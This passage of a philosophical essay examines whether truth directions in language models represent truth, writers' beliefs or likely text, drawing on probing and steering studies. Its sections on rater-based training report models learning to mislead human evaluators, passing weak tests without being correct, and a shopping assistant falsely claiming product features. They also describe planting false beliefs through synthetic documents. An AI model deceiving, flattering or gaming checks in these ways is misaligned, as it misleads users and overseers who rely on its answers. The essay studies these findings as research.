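In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) instead asks what explains the whole system's success at its task. A state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains how the system performs the task without relying on a further correlation. The frog's signal correlates with small dark things, but this explains how frogs feed only because small dark things tend to be food. The signal's correlation with food explains it directly. As a rough practical test, Shea suggests imagining each correlation slightly stronger or weaker. The best candidate is the one that would most improve performance if it were stronger and most harm it if it were weaker.

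*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says Shea emphasises "downstream consumers" and concludes that finding out what language models represent requires analysing their inner mechanisms. That conclusion seems right, although Shea's theory gives consumers no special role. Many later computations in a language model can read the same activation.

Both theories imply that a probe which reads an unused direction has not found a representation. If nothing in the model responds to the direction, no mechanism's success depends on what the direction corresponds to, and its correlation with truth does not explain the model's performance. Shea makes the same point about brains, where the timing of two neurons' signals may carry plenty of information but is irrelevant unless other neurons can detect it. David Chalmers also discusses information and use as conditions on content. Even if later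 computations respond to a direction, what the response is for depends on which of its effects training rewarded.

### Adjusting confidence in the next token

If later layers respond to the true side of the direction by giving more probability to text that agrees with the statement, much as Ravfogel and colleagues' small model became more confident after a true pair, this improves prediction only when such text follows. On Millikan's theory, the direction would then represent that such text is likely to follow. The statement doesn't have to be true, and nobody has to believe it, as with the advertisement for the useless hair tonic.

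Shea's practical test gives the same result. In the invented example of 1,000 statements, the response improved the prediction every time the text that followed agreed with the statement, but not every time the statement was true. Strengthening the response's correlation with agreement would therefore improve the prediction more than strengthening its correlation with truth.

However, Shea also gives a reason to expect that states partway through a computation represent something else. He discusses ALCOVE, a small network that learns to sort objects into two boxes by category. The activity of its middle units correlates both with which object is present and with that object's category, and strengthening either correlation would improve the sorting equally. Shea still holds that these units represent particular objects. He argues that if they represented categories, the network would represent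 the category twice, and the explanation of how it sorts would leave out a step.

A truth direction may also be an intermediate step in predicting text. Later layers might combine it with a separate signal for the kind of text, so that after a claim on the false side of the direction, the model predicts disagreement in an encyclopedia but more praise in an advertisement. The direction would then represent truth or writers' belief, and only the combination would represent likely text. In ordinary prose, belief is the better candidate, because facts affect the text through what writers believe.

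### Producing answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues used truth directions to change models' answers. Using labelled answers to questions, they looked for attention heads whose activations separated correct answers from incorrect ones. They then shifted those activations towards the correct side while LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna wrote new answers. This made the answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

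Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, reran the method on six more recent models and compared it with one of their own, which fits several directions and chooses the one closest to the model's current activation. Averaged over the six models, their results come to:

| Steering | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 73% |
| One fixed direction | 90% | 76% |
| Direction chosen for each input | 90% | 85% |

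Both methods raised truthfulness by only about three percentage points, and the newer one did better mainly because its answers were more informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful on this benchmark but not as informative. In Llama 2 7B, the fixed direction raised the share of truthful answers from 94% to 96%, while uninformative answers rose from 37% to 45%. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) adds that steering every answer equally can turn correct answers into incorrect ones.

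Steering also works for contrasts that have nothing to do with truth. When Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B to the right as it responded to left-leaning opinions, the share it turned into right-leaning ones rose from 12% to 51%. So successful steering alone shows little about what a direction represents. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that adding or subtracting their truth directions usually flipped a model's output. But they computed each direction by comparing the model's activations when it was told to support a statement with those when it was told to refute it, so adding the direction may only reverse the instruction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test with only six tasks, in which steering along a direction for correct answers changed what the model wrote but did not make it succeed more often.

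The information useful for producing answers depends on how training judged those answers. After next-token training alone, producing an answer is just predicting text, so the direction has the same content as before. If people rated the answers, training rewarded those the raters thought were right, which favours something close to writers' belief. The results on TruthfulQA don't show otherwise, because well-informed people accept the answers it counts as true, even where popular opinion differs. Wang and colleagues also fitted their directions to other questions from the same benchmark.

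### Taking an answer back

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when a model withdraws an answer it has just given. They asked three models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to separate questions contradicted it. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but answer "Chicago" when asked where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia then gave the model its own answer and let it continue writing. Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. On a second set of questions, asking for the child of a named parent, no model withdrew more than 15%.

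Yang and Jia fitted probes to 2,400 correct and incorrect answers from three unrelated quiz datasets, then applied the probes to the activation just after each model's answer. The probes predicted whether the model would retract the answer much better than they predicted whether it was correct. Steering confirmed that the direction affects retraction. Yang and Jia changed the activation only at the last token of the answer. Pushing it towards the false side made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, right or wrong, and pushing it towards the true side reduced retractions almost to zero.

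Part of this effect came from whether the model kept writing. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to the first set of questions. Steering towards the false side lowered this to 0.2%, and steering towards the true side raised it to 99%. Yang and Jia then added the word "is" after each answer, so that the model had to continue. The share of wrong answers it took back rose to 57% with this change alone, and to 97% when they also steered towards the false side. About half of the answers it took back under this steering were correct, so the later computations followed the direction even when it wrongly marked an answer as false.

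Patching, which copies one component's activity from a steered run into an unsteered one, can help locate the computations that respond to steering. Llama took back 98% of its wrong answers when Yang and Jia copied only the information that attention takes from the answer's last token, and 59% when they copied only the weights that determine how strongly Llama attends to the answer.

Yang and Jia conclude that the direction captures the model's own momentary belief about its answer rather than objective truth. Their conclusion is not about writers' beliefs, and it is compatible with the view that the direction represents truth, since a false belief is still a belief that something is true.

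The results fit the likely-text account at least as well. A retraction is text that disagrees with the answer, so a direction that represented whether the coming text will agree with the answer should predict retractions better than it predicts correctness. But the direction also helps cause retractions, so it may be an instruction rather than a forecast, like a nerve signal that correlates with an arm going up because it raises the arm. Shea calls this directive content, and the direction might mean something like "stand by this answer".

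We could use teleosemantics to choose between these readings if we knew why training kept the link between the direction and retraction. If models learned the link by predicting text in which people correct themselves, it worked when the writer went on to make a correction. If models learned it because raters rewarded retractions, it worked when the raters thought the model's answer was wrong. If the link is only a by-product, it has no function that could give the direction content.

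The training history is clearer for a version of Llama that Yang and Jia trained further. They taught it to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", depending on how the answer was labelled. It then rejected 85% of its wrong answers to the first set of questions. The original steering direction still controlled its verdicts, and the original probe's output now matched the facts more closely. The training counted a rejection as correct when the label marked the answer as wrong, so it favoured truth to the extent that the labels were accurate.

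### Acting on a claim

Suppose a programming manual says that a certain function returns names in alphabetical order. A model that treats this as true might write a program that searches the names without sorting them first. If the claim is false, the program will fail, even if the manual's author and every other programmer believe the claim.

If training rewarded the model for programs that worked, the mechanism that decides whether to sort succeeded when the direction matched the truth of the claim. On Millikan's theory, the direction then represents truth, and Shea's test gives the same result. A correlation with programmers' beliefs explains the program's success only if one adds that programmers are usually right about the function. In predicting prose, by contrast, truth was useful only because writers usually believe it. A correlation with text that agrees with the claim doesn't explain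 the success either, because a program can work without printing anything, even though a failed one may print an error message that contradicts the manual.

A model that has only learned to predict people's code might write the same program, without the sorting step, but its training rewarded it for matching what people wrote. Most published code presumably works, so the facts would have influenced this training too, but only through what programmers chose to publish.

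The closest result comes from Yang and Jia's experiment with school mathematics problems. They found solutions in which Llama had made a mistake partway through, and steered the model towards the false side of the direction at that point. In 20% of these cases, Llama retracted the mistake and reached the right final answer. So the direction can help a model succeed at a task where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the experiment doesn't show that training kept the direction for this purpose.

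### Human readers as consumers

People also respond to what models write, and in Millikan's theory the consumer of a signal can be a different individual from its producer, as with the beavers. Jumbly Grindrod applies this part of her theory to language models in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. On Millikan's account, people keep using a word or type of sentence because its effects benefit both speaker and hearer. For example, people keep making statements partly because statements give hearers true beliefs. A sentence inherits this function from earlier uses, regardless of what is going on in its producer's mind.

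Grindrod argues that a model's sentences belong to the history of how people have used the words. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not said anything, because earlier uses of the words don't explain the marks. Those uses do help explain a language model's output, because training made the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the words. So if a chatbot writes "stress causes ulcers", the sentence is about stress and ulcers, and it is false.

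This gives content to the output, but not automatically to the truth direction, because readers respond to the sentence and never see the activations. Grindrod denies that next-token training gives a model internal states that meet teleosemantic conditions for mental content, but still treats the model's sentences as meaningful. A researcher who reads the direction with a probe isn't the right kind of consumer either, because training didn't keep the direction for the researcher's benefit.

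Readers could still matter indirectly. When a beaver senses danger, a nerve signal makes it slap its tail, and the splash warns other beavers. Selection kept both the signal and the splash because the warning was useful, so the presence of danger helps to explain both. Similarly, developers could adjust a model's weights according to how well its answers served readers. If readers acted on the answers and reported whether they worked, truth would help to explain which internal states training kept. Readers' existing beliefs would explain more if they reported only whether they found the answers convincing.

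### When different uses need different things

A model might use one truth direction to predict text, answer questions and write programs. Usually the same activation would work for all three tasks. For a claim that most people get wrong, that activation might help the model predict what people write but make its program fail.

One proposal is that the direction represents a disjunction, such as "the statement is true or agreeing text is likely to follow". Shea mentions disjunctions as one way to describe what a very simple device represents, when the device never encounters one alternative without the other. They work badly when one alternative does occur without the other. Agreeing text is likely to follow a popular error, so the activation for that error would count as correct even when it caused the program to fail. Its correctness would then no longer help to explain success.

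A better option is to allow the content to differ between uses. When a chicken sees a predator, its call warns other chickens and also shows the predator that it has been noticed. In the worm *C. elegans*, the signal that moves the animal forward also switches off a reflex that would resist the movement. Shea takes the signal to be both an instruction to the muscles and a report to the reflex mechanism. Similarly, an activation could represent the coming text correctly for the mechanism that predicts it, and represent the world incorrectly for the mechanism that writes the program. This differs from Bergman's indeterminacy because each use has its own definite content.

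But different uses don't always require different contents. People seem to count tones, flashes and objects with the same brain system, while a separate signal records what they are counting. Shea concludes that this system represents number in every case, because that best explains how people can compare, say, the number of tones with the number of objects. A model might likewise use one record of truth for several purposes and add separate information about writers' mistakes. The direction would then need only one content, even though the mechanisms that use it succeed under different conditions.

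On "modern history" theories of function, recent selection determines what a trait is for. Penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, although their ancestors' wings did. An old function can survive if selection continues to remove changes that would damage it. Language models are first trained to predict text, so on these theories, predicting text would remain one of the direction's functions only if later training continued to preserve the direction's role in prediction.

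To get evidence that the direction represents truth rather than writers' beliefs, researchers would need a case in which acting on a widespread error fails. Suppose nearly every manual and forum post wrongly says that a function returns its results in order, and developers train a model by running the programs it writes. After training, the model's activation for that claim might fall on the false side of the direction, and the model might add a sorting step to its programs. If pushing the activation towards the true side removed that step and made the program fail, the model would be using the direction to act on the fact rather than the common belief. If the activation stayed on the true side and some other internal state caused the model to sort the results, the direction would more plausibly represent what programmers believe.

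## How further training could settle the content

Developers can train a model further by running its programs to see whether they work, giving it more documents to predict, teaching it to speak as a particular character, or rewarding it for answers that human raters like. These methods reward different things, and according to teleosemantics, a truth direction can gain a new content only if training rewards the model for something new. Training on more documents may move particular statements from the false side to the true side, but it still rewards the model for predicting text.

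### New documents

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 news articles, academic papers and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained Llama to predict these documents and 40,000 ordinary web documents.

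After this training, an ordinary truth probe usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. Persuasive prompts had the same effect on the probe, but models gave up the prompted claims more easily than the trained ones when challenged. For a stricter test, the researchers taught 20 false and 20 true claims to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and looked for any direction that grouped the false claims with other falsehoods and the true claims with other truths. The results depended on how plausible the false claims were.

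| Class of false claim | Example | Ordinary probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually true side | Caught none |
| Event before the model's knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually true side | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually true side | Caught |
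| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often still false side | Caught |

The stricter probe can flag a claim that the model doesn't reject, because the probe partly picked up how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does. The models also acted on most of the claims in other tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. The egregious claims had a weaker effect. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

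Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used more closely matched documents. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of 12,358 documents about people who use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks and settings and differed only in the main motive they gave these people: helping others, exploiting others, advancing themselves fairly, or getting a task done. They found the truth direction in the original model using statements about cities and Spanish words. In each trained model, claims about the motive described in its own documents lay nearer the true end of this direction than claims about the other motives, and this held when the claims were negated. Training had therefore moved the claims along a direction that already existed in the original model.

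These results fit all three accounts of what the direction represents, provided that a state can represent something incorrectly. The four descriptions of AI users conflict, so at most one of them is right. If the direction represents truth, at least three of the models are wrong. If it represents writers' beliefs, the models are probably wrong too, since a language model wrote the documents and no person may have believed them. Only the likely-text account makes all the readings correct, because more documents of the same kind would agree with them. This is weak evidence for that account, because training on thousands of unanimous documents would move the claim to the true side whether the direction represented truth, writers' beliefs or likely text.

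The exception for egregious falsehoods doesn't favour any account either. Llama's earlier training data included a great deal of text that treats gravity as an inverse square law. That text is evidence about gravity, about what physicists think and about what later text will say, so 40,000 new documents might fail to outweigh it whichever account is right.

Training on documents could separate the accounts if the writers' claims conflicted with the evidence they reported. For instance, every cookbook in a generated set might recommend baking cakes at 450°F but describe cakes repeatedly burning at that temperature and rising well at 350°F. Neither experiment included such a set.

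### Training a character

A model playing Charles Darwin writes what Darwin might have written, including some falsehoods. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether this changes what the model represents as true, using 15 characters from the past. For each character, they assembled 120 false statements that people of the time believed and 120 false statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected. Darwin's first list included "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Because all the statements are false, the two lists should score alike on a direction that represents truth, but the believed statements should score higher on one that represents the character's beliefs.

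The researchers compared three ways of training Llama 3.3 70B. Persona finetuning used 300 questions answered in character. Character training taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. The third method, training on bad medical advice, produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful material behaves badly in general. The researchers measured shifts on a scale where 0 is a model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average score for true ones.

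| Training | False statements measured | Shift towards true | Stood by false claims when challenged | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | Beliefs of the character's era | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | Beliefs of the character's era | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | Claims denying or endorsing historical atrocities | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

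The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it uses different statements and the last two columns cover a wider range of falsehoods than the shift does.

Persona finetuning gives the clearest result. The trained models stayed in character in 98% of their answers about their identity, yet the era's false beliefs rose only to 0.43 on the truth direction, while truths that the era accepted scored 0.86. The direction therefore doesn't simply represent what the current speaker believes. The models seem to carry that information in a second direction, which separates what the character would accept from what the character would reject. It was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (1 would mean that the directions were the same). This may explain why the truth direction hardly moved, since persona finetuning rewards answers that suit the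 character and a model can produce those using the second direction.

Two directions with a cosine near zero might still have something in common, so the cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Ying and colleagues compared many pairs of truth probes and found that the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's task. A version that gives more weight to the directions in which activations actually vary explained 98%. The experiment also doesn't separate truth from prevailing opinion, because modern writers reject the aether too.

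The small shift is also evidence against the view that the direction represents whether later text will agree, but it is weaker than it first seems. That view predicts a larger shift only if a model playing Darwin keeps agreeing with Darwin, and the models defended only 14% of these claims when challenged, often giving the claim up while staying in character. They were also somewhat more likely to defend statements that scored higher on the probe, defending about 7% of those well below the average score and 27% of those well above it.

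Emergent misalignment is harder to explain if the direction represents truth or writers' beliefs, because bad medical advice contains no evidence about historical atrocities and doesn't change what historians think of them. The shift makes some sense if the direction represents agreement, because the training made the model more likely to write text that endorses such claims. However, the training also rotated the truth direction itself (the cosine similarity between the directions before and after was about 0.58), and the researchers had to fit a new probe to each trained model. They also acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

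### Rewards from raters

Many developers train assistants on human ratings, usually through a second model that has learned to imitate the raters. Unlike pretraining, this training can reward text that nobody would have written. It favours answers that the raters consider right.

Training a model to win approval can make its answers more convincing without making them much more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest available tests, which is roughly how people with little time check a program. After this training, people given ten minutes to judge each program approved 14.3 percentage points more of them, but the programs were hardly more often correct. People accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. A probe did little better than guessing at finding the wrong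 programs, but the researchers had built it from yes-or-no answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", so its failure is weak evidence about truth directions.

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), the philosopher Brett Reynolds points out that what raters approve of is itself a fact, and that training can make a model track it very accurately. On this view, a model flatters because it has the wrong target, not because it tracks its target poorly.

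Training on ratings may change what a model does with information about truth, rather than make the *truth direction* represent what raters believe. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant to satisfy its users. When told that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% of the time afterwards. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions and treated the probabilities of its answers as its internal beliefs. These changed less than its claims did. They concluded that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it. This is indirect evidence about the activations, because answer probabilities are outputs.

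Ying and colleagues examined activations on science questions where a model changed its answer after a user claimed expertise and stated a preference. In the base version of Llama-70B, probes fitted to ordinary truths distinguished honest answers from flattering ones with a score of 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5. In the chat version, which had the usual further training, the score was 0.62. If that training had made the direction represent the user's opinion, the probes should have ranked the flattering answers higher, and the score would have fallen below 0.5. The direction seems to have become less informative about these answers, but it still tended to rank the honest ones higher.

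### Rewards from tests and proofs

Belief is more useful than truth for predicting ordinary prose because writers' beliefs shape what they write. Checkable rewards, such as those from a proof checker or from running a program's tests, remove that link because the result doesn't depend on what any rater expected.

Reynolds argues that rewards based on tests can correct a model against a target that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, as long as the test suits the target and doesn't share the model's errors. The correction covers only what the test covers, and it stops when training stops. A model that learned arithmetic from a checker still can't determine whether today's figure is right. Reynolds is concerned with reliability and offers no theory of content. On most teleosemantic theories, the end of training matters less than it does for Reynolds, because past selection fixes a state's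 function, but the limited scope of the tests matters more. Rewards for correct programs tie the function of a model's states to facts about programs, and extending this to claims about ulcers would take a further argument.

Several groups have looked for signs of correctness in reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the activations after each intermediate answer in six such models. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones well, scoring above 0.9 for one model on competition mathematics. They were much more accurate in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on long solutions than in the ordinary chat version.

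Checkable rewards may not explain this difference, because the Llama version had learned by imitating solutions that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written. Only one of the six models, QwQ-32B, had itself been through reinforcement learning. The probes also didn't generalize very well. One that scored 0.82 on school mathematics scored 0.56 on logic puzzles.

A signal of correctness also needs something that uses it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-3B to predict whether a whole solution was right, with a score of 0.95. When they tried to correct mistakes by steering with this signal, the accuracy of two models rose by at most four percentage points. Choosing among 12 solutions by the probe's score gave 62% correct answers in the smaller model, while a majority vote gave 75%. They call the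 signal "diagnostic, not causal".

An unused signal would have no content, but these experiments don't quite show that this one is unused. Even if it can't correct errors, a model might use it to express doubt or check its work. There was little sign of that either. When asked how confident they were, the models gave an average rating of 4.55 out of 5 for their wrong solutions and 4.87 for their correct ones.

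The signal may also differ from whatever leads a model to the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied 25 tasks and found that, for most questions, some direction makes the model answer correctly without writing out its reasoning. Each question had its own direction, even within a single task. By contrast, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computed a general direction for correct answers from 50 labelled examples, and it scored only 0.693 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

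The training history is clearest in a small case. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studies Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. In one example, the model had to combine 19, 36, 55 and 7 to make 65, and a correct solution is 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. The model earned one reward for a correct solution and another for laying out its reasoning in the right format. It learned to try one combination after another, marking each attempt with "this works" or "not", and the researchers could examine its activations just before it chose. A state that leads the model to write "this works" helps to earn the reward when the attempt reaches the target, regardless of anyone's opinion. That is a good argument that the state's content is about the world. But the content is something like "this attempt makes 65", and nothing yet connects it with the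 direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia".

AI systems can reach truths that experts did not expect. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, and many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found.

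OpenAI's result does not show which internal state the system used to find the proof. Experts would accept each of the proof's steps on reading it, so a direction that represented informed opinion could have guided them about as well as one that represented truth. The system could even have marked the hypothesis itself as true until the proof was complete.

### An experiment with matched models

Wen and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one that would help most. They rewarded some models for passing a quick check and trained others on full correctness. The second group gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. But the study compared only what the models wrote. A similar study could compare their activations, using tasks on which the raters' beliefs differ from the facts.

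A hypothetical experiment uses a new programming library with 1,000 functions and a manual that is wrong about 200 of them. For example, the manual might list a function's results as numbered from 0 when they are numbered from 1. Researchers train two copies of a model on the manual and on forum posts that repeat it, then give both copies the same programming tasks. Each task includes the manual's entry for a function and a log of what the function returned. The researchers reward one copy when its program works and the other when raters who trust the manual expect its program to work. The tasks cover 500 of the functions, including 100 that the manual gets wrong, and the researchers keep the other 500 for testing.

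A copy that always followed the manual would be rewarded on all 500 training functions if raters decided the reward, but on only 400 if the reward depended on running the program. A copy that always followed the log would be rewarded on 400 under the raters and on all 500 under the program. The two copies see the same material and differ only in which answers are rewarded.

The researchers then test the model on the manual's false claims about the remaining functions. They also put these claims in a tutorial whose author clearly accepts the manual, so that text that agrees with them is likely to follow. The table shows where, on each view, the activation should fall if the model's states are working properly.

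| View of the direction | Copy rewarded by running programs | Copy rewarded by raters | First copy, reading the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| It represents truth, whatever later training rewards | False side | False side | False side |
| It represents writers' beliefs, whatever later training rewards | True side | True side | True side |
| It represents whether agreeing text will follow | False side | True side | True side |
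| Its content depends on what later training rewards | False side | True side | False side |

Researchers would have to fit the probes to statements on which the manual and the facts agree, since any other labels would build the answer into the probes. The prompts should also match, at least in whether they include an instruction, though Poulis and colleagues found that the instruction's exact wording made little difference to the direction. Because further training can rotate the direction, it would be sensible to read each copy with both the original probe and a new one.

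The researchers would also need to steer the model's activations, because a model can make mistakes about whatever its states represent. If they pushed the activation for the false statement "this function numbers its results from 0" towards the true side, the copy whose rewards came from running its programs should write a program that counts from 0 and fails. If steering made no difference, some other state would be guiding the program, and the truth direction would have gained no new function from the rewards.

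Someone could object that even the best result would show only that the direction represents "a program that relies on this will pass the test", not that it represents a fact about the function. Programs can pass tests without being correct, as happened when a reward for passing two simple tests produced programs that were no better overall. Including some functions with faulty tests would help distinguish the two interpretations. If the tests are sound, the fact about the function is the more natural interpretation, because it explains why the program passed. If the tests had been wrong in the same way throughout training, "will pass the test" would be the better interpretation.

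### Whether a new function replaces the old one

Ordinary further training seems to leave truth directions largely unchanged. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before and after the training that makes them assistants. The truth directions in the two versions of each model were very similar, and a direction from one version could steer the other. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more.

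A truth direction that stays the same during later training might have gained a second function, or the training might simply not have affected it. If it merely survives training on programs, it hasn't acquired a new function, just as WD-40 hasn't in Grzankowski and colleagues' example.

Researchers could test for this by damaging the direction just before the further training begins. If rewarding the model for working programs restored the direction, that training would be selecting for it. Researchers could then check whether the restored direction followed the facts or the manual where the two differ.

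The old function may also continue, because developers often keep rewarding a model for predicting text. Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web documents into their training, and training on ratings commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model's predictions. With such a mixture, training could keep a direction both because it helps predict what people write and because it helps get programs right. If developers dropped text prediction, the old function would lapse according to "modern history" theories but remain according to theories that count the whole history. It is unclear how those theories should weigh trillions of tokens of text against a much smaller number of tests.
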